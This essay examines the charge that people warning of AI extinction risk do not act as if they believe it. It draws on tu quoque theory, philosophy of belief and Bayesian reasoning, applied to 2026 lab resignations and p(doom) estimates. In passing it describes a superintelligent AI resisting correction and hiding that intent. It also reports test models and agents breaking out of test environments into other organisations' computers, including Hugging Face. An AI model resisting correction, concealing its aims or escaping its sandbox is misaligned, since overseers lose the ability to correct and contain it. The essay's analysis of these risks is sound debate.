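# The "You Don't Act Like You Believe It" Argument Against AI Risk Concern

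## The charge and the people it is made against

Some of the researchers and executives who build artificial intelligence, and some academics and writers, warn that it could kill everyone on Earth. Many of them work at the companies building it, pay into pensions, raise children and own ordinary shares. Critics reply that nobody who believed the warning would live like that, and that the public can therefore discount it. This argument (here called "the charge") had circulated for years on economists' blogs and AI forums before it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

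On Tuesday, 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies, along with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI systems ("AI labs"). He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. In posts on X that appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said senior people softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private.

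Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, but neither he nor Hubinger resigned.

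Earlier warnings of this kind received much less attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from the labs since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

Many of these new readers could not believe that AI researchers think this way. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes two forms of this disbelief. Some people explained the posts as publicity, meant to bring on regulation or raise share prices. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* is a partisan example. It declared "This was an op" and cited Anthropic's coming stock-market flotation and the rivals that new rules might shut out. Other people thought the belief had to be a pretence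 because a real believer would be bombing data centres instead of posting. Unlike the publicity theory, this argument from conduct doesn't depend on a motive to deceive, so it applies equally to a professor who owns no shares in AI companies.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

The fear is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. In a second post, reported in NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end*, Hubinger says he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Developers train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Marks as saying that they have only "methods that can nudge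 AIs towards better behavior". A weak system with slightly wrong goals does limited damage, but a system much more capable than its overseers would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would stop it reaching its goals, and it might be able to hide this until resistance was likely to succeed. Goedecke ranks an engineered pathogen as the most plausible means of killing people and nuclear war next, and adds that people might die as a side effect of some other project, as ants do under a new road. Worried researchers also point to the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers without being told to. Critics dispute much of this argument, above all the assumption that present methods lead to superintelligence.

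### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. P(doom) is slang for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the milder point that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. Both describe p(doom) fairly, but neither settles the charge, which is about whether people hold the credence they state, because a person can sincerely hold a badly founded credence.

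A p(doom) is also meaningless until the speaker says which outcome it covers and by when. The essay *Varieties of doom* argues that the word is used for different outcomes and for different accounts of how the harm would come about. The best-known estimates show the problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects estimates from Elon Musk, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. Hinton gave a time span of thirty years for his estimate in a BBC Radio 4 interview in December 2024. Nolan adds a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

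| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years | Axios; BBC Radio 4 for the time span |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | human extinction | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Typical researcher, 2022 | 5% | extinction or similarly severe outcome | none | Nolan |
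| Typical researcher, 2022 | 10% | the same, through loss of control of AI | none | Nolan |

Amodei's number is the largest in the table but possibly the mildest claim, since things can go very badly without human extinction. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates look similar but cover different time spans. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Hinton's 10 to 20% over thirty years is between 0.35% and 0.75% a year. Hinton may since have moved nearer to Hubinger, as Zeteo, a news outlet, reports him saying on the BBC that week that 10% was a reasonable estimate. In the survey, the figure for catastrophe from losing control of AI is twice the figure for catastrophe from AI in general. It should be no larger, because losing control is only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so people evidently don't have settled estimates of these risks.

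Some of the coverage also got Hubinger's date wrong. His figure was for the next decade, which runs to 2036, whereas Coxon had written about the end of the decade. Shendruk restated Hubinger's figure as a chance of doom by 2030, and the same date appears in the title of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column that also discusses whether to bother with a pension. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years comes to a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may not spread it evenly, but any test of whether he acts on his belief should at least start with the forecast he gave.

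### What the critics point to

The most common complaint is that people who warn about AI keep working on it. Zeteo listed lab employees who had endorsed Coxon's warning but stayed in their jobs, and asked whether the one who had talked of burning his equity would still do it once the IPO had made it valuable. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had earlier said much the same of Amodei: "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas). The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes the remark.

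Other critics look at private life. *You can't really bet on doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a story by the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement and for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom was willing to bet that the belief had not changed how the man lived. People who worry about AI and then have children face a similar charge.

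Economists tend to ask about money. Tyler Cowen asks why worriers hold ordinary investments instead of positioning themselves to gain from a crash. He and fellow economist Bryan Caplan have repeatedly challenged them to bet on their forecasts. Finally, critics point out that worriers do nothing drastic, such as committing sabotage or fleeing to the woods.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the charge has four lines:

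1. These people assert a high risk that AI will kill everyone.
2. Anyone who believed that would do X.
3. They do not do X.
4. So they do not believe it.

The reasoning is valid, because if belief guarantees X and X is missing, then belief is missing too. Any fault must therefore be in the premises.

"High" in premise 1 covers a very wide range of probabilities. Bloom's professor, at 99%, was saying that he expected to be dead within about a decade. Someone at 10% thinks survival is nine times as likely as death. The Irish Times made this point when it told readers that there was an almost 90% chance of humans still existing and encouraged them to make the most of it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, accuses AI optimists of blurring this distinction. He writes that they label everyone with a safety concern a "doomer" and then wonder why these people do not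 behave as if the world were doomed, instead of finding out what they believe.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and critics fill in the X differently. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times op-ed of June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the only acceptable response for companies that believed their own warnings would be to stop. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could do nothing about this because automotive technology was too important to slow down. Cowen's X is a financial position, Bloom's is having nothing in a pension, and for the people Goedecke describes it is a bomb. A researcher who resigned would meet Newport's standard but not Cowen's. Each X also depends on its own assumptions, such as that one person's resignation would lower the risk, or that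 the winnings from a crash would arrive in time to spend. Premise 2 is therefore several premises, and refuting one does little to refute the others.

Premise 3 is a factual claim, and it is false for some people. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. *You can't really bet on doom*, which has some sympathy with the critics, grants that many prominent worriers put a great deal of their time and money into preventing the outcome they fear. A critic therefore has to say who the charge applies to, as well as what conduct it is based on.

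Few critics, if pressed, would insist that belief guarantees any particular act. They would say that a believer would probably do X. This makes premise 2 easier to defend, and it makes line 4 a matter of degree. Failing to do X is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that sincere believers usually do X and insincere ones usually don't.

### Three conclusions

Critics use the charge to argue that the speaker's real credence is lower than the stated one, that the speaker is lying, or that the risk itself is small.

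The easiest of these conclusions to reach is that the worriers' credence is lower than they say. Cowen argues for it in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). Worriers could cheaply buy put options, contracts that pay out if a price falls below a set level before a set date, and few of them do. Perhaps, he suggests, they sense "deep down" that AI "really won't be that bad after all". In this account, the worriers have honestly misjudged their own minds, as people often do. If the premises hold, the argument shows only that their real credence is below the stated one, by an unknown amount.

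To call the speaker a liar, a critic must also show that the speaker knows about the gap. LeCun came close when he said that Amodei's choice of work made him "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", though he allowed for another explanation, a "huge superiority complex", in which case Amodei might mean every word. A critic who alleges lying has to rule out that possibility, along with muddle, habit and weakness of will. The critic also has to rule out the reading Newport adopted in September in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), where he took the Anthropic staff at their word about what they believed and condemned them for carrying on regardless. That criticism is harsher than an accusation of exaggeration, and it is incompatible with the charge because it assumes the belief is real.

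The conclusion that the risk is small requires the speaker's private credence to be low and to be a good guide to the facts. It does not require anyone to have lied, which would be easier to infer from conduct. Showing that the private credence is lower than the stated one does not show that it is low. If Hubinger's real figure were 3%, he would have overstated it by a factor of three or more, but a 3% chance of everyone dying would still be far higher than the risk people accept from an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, the comparison Axios draws. Some critics also undermine the second requirement themselves. LeCun considers Amodei "deluded" about the dangers and power of current AI, and if he is right, Amodei's private opinion is poor evidence that the risk is small. Even a well-informed private doubt would be only one piece of evidence, to weigh alongside the technical arguments and the views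 of researchers who have no lab job to justify.

People who think the risk is small for technical reasons don't need to make the charge, and some don't. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but rejects the forecast. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that it may not be possible, and that scaling up today's language models will not be nearly enough. Right or wrong, those claims don't depend on what worried researchers at Anthropic do with their pensions.

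## When pointing to hypocrisy is a fallacy and when it is relevant

Logicians would class the charge as a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which answers a claim by pointing out that the speaker does not live by it. In the stock example, a father tells his son not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son replies that his father smokes. If the son means that smoking is therefore safe, he is wrong, because tobacco harms lungs whatever his father does. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a conference paper, makes the same point about a lazy man who recommends exercise. His laziness has no bearing on the medical evidence that determines whether he is right.

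This refutes the crudest version of the charge, which concludes that AI is safe because a researcher has a pension. But given how his father acts, the son can still reasonably wonder whether his father means what he says.

### What the son gets right

The philosopher Scott Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, rebuilt the son's reply as a better argument. In the fallacious form, a speaker recommends an action because of some claim and does not follow the recommendation, so the claim is false or the action is not worth doing. Aikin's improved form has a different conclusion:

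1. A speaker recommends an action because of some claim.
2. The speaker does not follow the recommendation.
3. So the speaker is insincere about the recommendation, the claim or both.
4. Only a sincere speaker can be an authority on the matter.
5. So the speaker is not an authority on it.

The step from line 2 to line 3 relies on a principle Aikin calls "actions speak louder than words", which holds that people who fail to act on what they say are not really committed to it, or are committed to the opposite. Line 4 is easier to accept, because people defer to an expert in order to adopt the expert's opinion, and an insincere expert does not tell them what that opinion is.

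A critic who argues this way about Hubinger would conclude only that nobody should raise their own estimate of the danger because of his 10%. Sincerity is also necessary but not sufficient for authority. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting him set the pace of AI development. Karpf objects because Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

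Aikin's argument fits some of the charge's targets badly, because the speakers in his examples give advice. When the father says "don't smoke", it is clear what following his advice would involve. Bloom's professor gave a forecast and, as far as the story goes, no advice about pensions. The critic supplies the advice to stop saving, then faults the professor for not following it. Aikin's principle is broad enough to cover people who fail to act in accord with a claim, as well as those who ignore their own recommendations. But the two sides are arguing about which actions would accord with a forecast about AI.

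### Circumstances, habits and timing

Aikin places three restrictions on the argument. One is that the circumstances must be similar. A small child with a 7:30 bedtime may complain that his father stays up later, but the father needs less sleep, so there is no double standard.

Much of the argument about AI labs depends on this restriction. In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, proposed a pause in which labs could verify that their rivals had stopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), their reason was that a slowdown without coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. A lab that recommends a coordinated pause but keeps working without one has not broken its own rule, because the rule applies only when its rivals stop too.

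Other proposals apply already. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. OpenAI can slow down voluntarily without a treaty, so critics could fairly hold the remark against it if it never did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) goes further than Anthropic's June proposal and writes that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. If "we" means the industry under new rules, Anthropic can consistently wait for those rules, but if it includes Anthropic now, critics can fairly test the company's commitment by its next few releases.

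The conduct must also be regular. Aikin imagines a vegetarian who gives in once and eats a plate of ribs at a barbecue. She is weak-willed, but she still thinks eating meat is wrong. Matthews, in *Attacking authority*, similarly argues that an addict who warns others off the drug is weak-willed, not hypocritical, and that the addiction adds to his authority on the subject.

A full-time job at an AI lab is regular conduct, so the charge passes this test more easily when it concerns employment than when it concerns a single purchase or a single talk to investors. But the regular conduct has to be the speaker's own. An essay on a Tel Aviv University website complains that many of the companies giving the loudest warnings also resist meaningful oversight. That pattern would be damaging in any one company. But Amodei says that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, and a critic can't show that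 one company is hypocritical by combining its warnings with another company's lobbying.

Finally, the statement and the action must be close in time, and the action must be the speaker's own, taken as a mature person. Aikin gives the example of an atheist whose opponent reminds him that he was once an altar boy, but people change their minds. Hinton spent decades on the research that led to today's systems, but that work is not evidence against the warnings he gave after leaving Google. Amodei writes that he became convinced of the need to slow down only "over the last few months", so Anthropic's rapid releases in 2025 do not contradict the essay he published in September 2026, though anything the company has done since then might.

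Coxon is a harder case because he worked on AI models until he resigned, and Aikin's wording covers conduct shortly before a statement as well as shortly after it. Read literally, it would make anyone who quits in protest a hypocrite. But Aikin limits the time frame because people change their minds, and a resignation often reflects a change of mind. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, combined with the pressure to win.

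Aikin's account also requires that a hypocrite pose as a model for others, a condition that critics of the labs could use more than they do. Hubinger hardly does this, since he said in public that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei comes much closer when he writes that Anthropic has tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit" and to set an example that other companies would have to match. A company that asks for trust on those grounds gives people reason to compare its conduct with its words.

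### Attacking somebody else's authority

In most disputes about AI, the alleged hypocrite is a third party. One person says that researchers at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone, and another replies that those researchers still work there. Aikin gives two similar cases. Someone cites Al Gore on global warming and is told that Gore flies everywhere, or cites Noam Chomsky on ethical investment and is told that Chomsky's portfolio includes oil companies and military contractors. Strictly speaking, these are "he too" arguments rather than "you too" arguments. If the reply succeeds, the person who cited Gore loses a source and so has less support for the claim.

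Pointing out one expert's inconsistency has a limited effect, because the person may have other sources and the reply has to work against each of them separately. The fact that Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic does not weaken an appeal to Hinton or to academics who never had a lab job. Matthews adds, as a matter of fairness, that an absent expert has had no chance to explain the inconsistency, so the critic has challenged the expert but has not refuted them.

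Aikin also allows attacks on a speaker's competence when the speaker fails at something in the same general area as the advice. A father who drinks too much may have no standing to lecture on healthy living, even if he has never smoked. But Aikin thinks it is a stretch to dismiss what William Bennett, an American conservative who wrote about virtue, said about honesty because he gambled. Some of the conduct that critics cite against AI researchers is similarly far from the researchers' field. Cowen may be right that worried people neglect cheap put options, but plenty of good engineers are poor investors, so clumsiness with options is weak evidence of incompetence in machine learning.

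### When hypocrisy suggests that a proposal will not work

Hypocrisy can also count against a proposal itself. Suppose the people who recommend a plan have the means to follow it and are in the circumstances it was made for, but regularly fail to follow it. One explanation is that nobody can follow it in practice. If so, the plan should be dropped, since people have no duty to do what they cannot do. Aikin takes this argument from the conservative writer Peter Schweizer, who asked how liberal prescriptions could work for everyone else if they did not work for the liberals who wrote them.

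In the AI debate, the proposed plan is to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes someone from the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is right, it is a serious objection to calls for a pause, but not to the warning that AI is dangerous. A danger is worse when people have no practical way to avoid it, so proving that slowing down is impossible would give people more reason to worry.

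The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws and research into how models work, are too modest for someone who "genuinely believes" that AI may endanger civilisation within a year or two. It then argues that nobody in the industry could stop developing AI even if they wanted to, because employees would defect, investors would sue and China would continue. The second argument weakens the first, because if a sincere person in Amodei's position could not stop, his failure to stop is not a sign of insincerity.

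Aikin makes a similar defence of Gore with a story about a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but a passenger who rushes him alone will be shot. Someone who says "we should all rush him" and stays seated is not a hypocrite. Worried lab staff describe their position in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to The AI Daily Brief, the statement argues that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that survival depends on coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better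 by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped.

The train story is too generous to the labs. Its passengers are bystanders who don't help the robber by staying seated, whereas the labs are among the handful of organisations creating the danger, and a lab that keeps training models may well speed up the race. Acting alone is also not always as hopeless as rushing an armed man. After OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its model development and survived. Newport proposes that the labs take a narrower step and stop racing to strengthen agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools. He thinks this would cost Anthropic and OpenAI essentially none of their projected revenue. If he is right about the cost, the need for coordination does not excuse them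 from taking that step.

Aikin also offers a reply he calls "tu quoque judo" because it uses the force of the accusation against the accuser. If even Gore, who has money and good reason to avoid the embarrassment, cannot do his work without flying, then society lacks alternatives to burning fuel, as he has been saying. The smoking father can likewise reply that he smokes although he thinks he shouldn't, which is what one would expect if cigarettes are addictive.

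A lab could similarly say that its failure to slow down proves how strong the competitive pressure is. Coxon makes a similar point from outside the labs when he tells Axios that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This argument supports only the part of the warning that concerns competition, and has no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would turn on its makers. It also needs evidence of the pressure besides the failure itself. A father who has tried four times to quit has a better claim to be addicted than one who has never tried. Without such evidence, every failure to act would count in the speaker's favour, so no conduct could count against anyone.

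### What someone would say in another position

Critics sometimes tell a speaker, "you'd be singing a different tune if you were in that situation". Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, think this reply is relevant when the imagined situation would improve the speaker's judgement, and irrelevant when it would distort it. Telling an opponent of the death penalty that he would want it if someone murdered his child is a bad argument, because grief and rage are poor guides to a just punishment. It is a better argument to tell fans of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, that they would admit the team plays dirty if they supported someone else, because loyalty biases fans' judgement.

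Both sides of the AI debate use replies like these. Critics tell lab researchers that they would not talk about extinction if they held no shares in AI companies. It is reasonable to ask what the researchers would say without shares, since money can distort judgement as much as loyalty can. But the critics' prediction is doubtful, and Coxon has partly tested it. He gave up his unvested Anthropic shares and kept saying the same thing, telling Axios that he no longer gains from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The test is imperfect because he still owns shares in OpenAI.

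The insiders' version is that sceptics would be frightened too if they had seen what people in the labs have seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead. Lab researchers may see more than outsiders, but their salaries and the company of people who share their fears may also make them less able to judge it calmly. Coxon himself described what felt like "excessive paranoia" inside Anthropic about OpenAI and China.

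In a commentary published alongside the paper, the philosopher Christoph Lumer doubts that any such reply amounts to a good argument. Two inconsistent commitments cannot both stand, but the inconsistency does not show which one to give up. A researcher who fears AI and works at a lab could lower their estimate of the risk, leave the job, or explain why the two are compatible. Lumer thinks the critic is entitled to ask for one of these responses, but that asking does not prove anything. He also disputes the premise that one position is better for judging than another. Nobody judges infallibly from any position, and a critic would have to know the right answer to show that people in one position are right more often.

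Anderson and colleagues reply with the example of someone who insists that Odysseus never gets home in the *Odyssey*. One can, without begging the question, tell him that he would think otherwise if he had read to the end. That works because anyone can check the book. Lumer's objection has more force in the debate about AI risk, because nobody can look up how AI development ends.

His idea of a request also suggests a fairer way to use the charge. According to Matthews, a speaker fails to meet such a request when they have not satisfactorily explained the inconsistency and there is no innocent explanation for that failure. Only then should listeners refuse to accept the claim on the speaker's word. Anthropic has at least offered an explanation. Lawfare quotes its statement that building a technology it considers dangerous is "a calculated bet", because others will build it anyway and might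 care less about safety. A critic now has to show what is wrong with the bet, not just point to the inconsistency. Bloom's professor did worse by avoiding the questions. This counts against him more than any savings would, although embarrassment at a festival might be an innocent explanation.

### Testimony and argument

All the relevant forms of the charge, except the one about impracticable proposals, attack the speaker's authority. They matter most when a claim depends on that authority. Matthews distinguishes citing an expert from arguing *with* authority, as when a doctor tells a patient not to go back to work and the only reason given is that a doctor says so. If the patient discovers that the doctor privately thinks otherwise, that reason is gone. If the doctor had also provided a scan that any other doctor could read, the patient would still have the scan as evidence.

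"Trust me, I work there" is testimony, and its value depends on whether the speaker is sincere and knows the subject. An argument whose premises other people can check does not depend on its author's sincerity, because hypocrisy does not change whether the premises are true. AI warnings include both testimony and checkable arguments, often in the same document.

| Warning | What a listener must take on trust | What a listener can check |
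|---|---|---|
| Coxon: people building AI fear that it will kill everyone, and say so in private (Axios) | That he heard this and reports it fairly | Whether colleagues agree in public, as Hubinger and Marks did |
| Hubinger: above 10% within a decade (Axios) | That this is his real estimate, and that he is a good judge | Very little, since he gave a number without a derivation |
| Marks: senior staff worry more (Axios) | His impression of his colleagues | Very little without a survey |
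| Anthropic: AI systems can complete ever longer tasks | That the tests are sound | Published test results |
| Anthropic: AI already speeds up its own research | The company's internal figures | Whether the figures fit the public results |
| Yudkowsky: a superintelligent AI could destroy all human life (Goedecke) | Nothing about his private beliefs | Whether his premises are true and his conclusion follows |

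The September posts are almost entirely testimony. Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said in the same article that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. Both remarks are fair. Testimony from people with special access can be valuable because outsiders cannot check it, which is also why outsiders need to know whether the witnesses are sincere.

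*Tu Quoque?* allows that a speaker's conduct may refute a descriptive claim when the claim covers the speaker. Someone who works eighteen hours a day and says that all human beings are lazy is a counterexample to their own claim. Coxon's most famous sentence is about what the people building AI believe, so their conduct bears on whether the sentence is true as well as on whether to trust him. A critic who cites their behaviour against it commits no fallacy of relevance, though the behaviour may be weak evidence.

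Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that do AI research, mixes claims that outsiders can check with claims they must take on trust. It says that a model released in 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, a model a year later could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and another a year after that could complete tasks that take twelve hours. The last increase is eightfold, or one doubling every four months, which matches the rate the essay gives for the current trend. Anyone can repeat that calculation and look up the test results behind it. Outsiders can't check the company's internal figures in the same way. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, and that in a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with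 AI as without. Anthropic does volunteer, as an advertiser probably would not, that its count of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of extinction. The essay says only that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control, and that such systems are not inevitable. The evidence is much stronger on how fast AI is improving than on whether it will kill anyone. Hubinger's 10% depends on his judgement about questions the evidence doesn't settle, and a listener most needs him to be sincere about that judgement.

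Goedecke points out that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life, and that people in his circle were explaining their reasons when the subject sounded like science fiction. Goedecke takes this record as proof of sincerity. Published arguments also make sincerity less important, because a reader can look for a faulty premise in an argument from 2008 without knowing how its author invests his savings.

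A layman who catches an expert in hypocrisy has some reason to distrust even an argument that looks sound. Aikin warns that bad arguments easily pass for good ones among people who don't know a field, and he calls a speaker's hypocrisy "meta evidence" that the argument may rest on selected facts or leave out standard objections. This reason for distrust weakens as other people check the argument, especially people who would be glad to find a mistake. It is strongest for something like Anthropic's internal figures, where the company chose what to publish and outsiders can't see what it left out.

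Critics of the warnings also rely on testimony. Newport argues that ordinary coding agents are not dangerous, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of their activity that found no high-severity incidents. He may well be right, but his readers have only OpenAI's word for the result. Anyone who dismisses the labs' warnings because lab staff can't be trusted needs another reason to believe the labs' reassurances.

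## What a person's conduct can show about their beliefs

Aikin's principle that actions speak louder than words works only if belief and action are closely connected. Dispositionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that to believe something is to be ready to act and react in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as typical examples agreeing with a claim when asked, being surprised if it proves false, and relying on it when making plans. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Gilbert Ryle's case of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater will say so and warn others, but will also skate warily, shudder and picture disasters. On Ryle's view, someone who gave the warning and then raced across the pond would lack much of what makes up that belief.

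In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel defends a "behaviorally demanding" account of belief, on which people who sincerely affirm a claim but don't live by it do not really or fully believe it. He favors this account because he thinks we ought to care most about how people act in the world and react to it. The charge has no better philosophical support than this account, because a critic who accepts the account can grant that Hubinger is sincere and still deny that he fully believes what he says.

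The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey applied the same idea to credences in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He took the strength of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it, so an observer can measure it from the person's choices, most simply their bets. In a related approach called revealed preference, economists infer what people want from what they choose and ignore what they say. Cowen reasons this way about people who worry about AI risk but buy no put options.

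Dispositionalists say that a person who believes a claim acts as though it were true. This test is easy to misapply when the belief is about a probability. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% expects humanity to survive, so acting as though extinction were certain would contradict their estimate. A critic should look for conduct that suits a chance of about one in ten, which is much harder to recognise than conduct that suits a certainty.

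### Belief needs company

The standard objection to dispositionalism, which goes back at least to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that people with the same belief behave differently if their other beliefs and desires differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry and think the umbrella will keep the water off.

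A researcher who fears AI will resign from an AI lab only if they also think resigning would help, or want no part in the work regardless. That reason must also matter more to them than their salary, their colleagues and perhaps their visa. A critic who sees the researcher stay can't tell whether they lack the fear, lack a reason to resign, or have stronger reasons to stay. Inferring preferences from choices, which economists call revealed preference, has the same weakness. A choice depends on both beliefs and desires, so an economist can work out one only by assuming the other.

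Ramsey later became more cautious. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of credence in favour of a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. A credence inferred from someone's choices is then only as reliable as the assumption that they choose this way, which is doubtful for the many people who have never read their pension paperwork.

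Some beliefs barely show in conduct. The encyclopedia mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and has strong reasons to hide it, and an American who never travels but believes there is at least one church in Nice. The AI debate has mild versions of both. Coxon said that senior lab staff soften their language for the press, and an accountant who puts the risk at 10% may have no useful way to act on it.

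Psychologists can't supply the missing rule either. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025) argues that journalists and lay observers often assume that beliefs drive behaviour, but that existing psychological theories don't explain when a particular belief will. A critic who says that a believer "would probably do X" is therefore using ordinary judgement about people. That judgement may be good enough in a clear case, like the skater, but the conduct at issue in the AI debate is seldom so clear.

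The objection can also be taken too far, because a defender can always find some further belief or desire that explains the conduct away. Schwitzgebel accepts that some excuses are legitimate. A skater who gives no warning because he hasn't seen the others still believes the ice is thin. But if every exception has an excuse, no claim about what a person believes could be wrong. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse that would make such claims useless for predicting anything. Worried researchers may have good reasons for keeping a pension, keeping their jobs and refusing a bet. A critic can accept each of these reasons and still fairly ask where in the researchers' lives the belief does make a difference.

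### How much a pension shows

The strength of conduct as evidence depends on a likelihood ratio: how probable the conduct is if the person is sincere, divided by how probable it is if the person is not. If the ratio is 1, the conduct reveals nothing. If it is below 1, the conduct counts against sincerity, and the further below, the more it counts. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact effect:

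odds of sincerity afterwards = odds of sincerity before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a speaker claims to believe there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, but pays into a pension. A listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is sincere. Of sincere speakers, 85% would pay into a pension, because a 90% chance of survival still gives them most of the usual reason to save. Of those who are pretending, 95% would. So among 100 sincere speakers and 100 pretenders, 180 would pay in, and 85 of those would be sincere. Learning about the pension therefore lowers the listener's confidence from 50% to about 47%.

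Now suppose that the speaker claims 95% within ten years. Far fewer sincere people would save for an old age they did not expect to reach, though some would, because an employer enrolled them or a spouse insisted. If the figure is 30% instead of 85%, the sincere are 30 of 125 savers, and confidence falls to 24%. The same pension is much stronger evidence against the second speaker. The listener's starting point matters too:

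| Confidence in sincerity before | After the pension, speaker claims 10% | After the pension, speaker claims 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 7% |
| 50% | 47% | 24% |
| 90% | 89% | 74% |

The charge is stronger against people who claim to be more confident. If Bloom's professor, who claimed 99%, was saving normally, it is a serious problem for him, but it is only a slight one for Hubinger. Critics who draw equally strong conclusions about both are making a mistake about probability.

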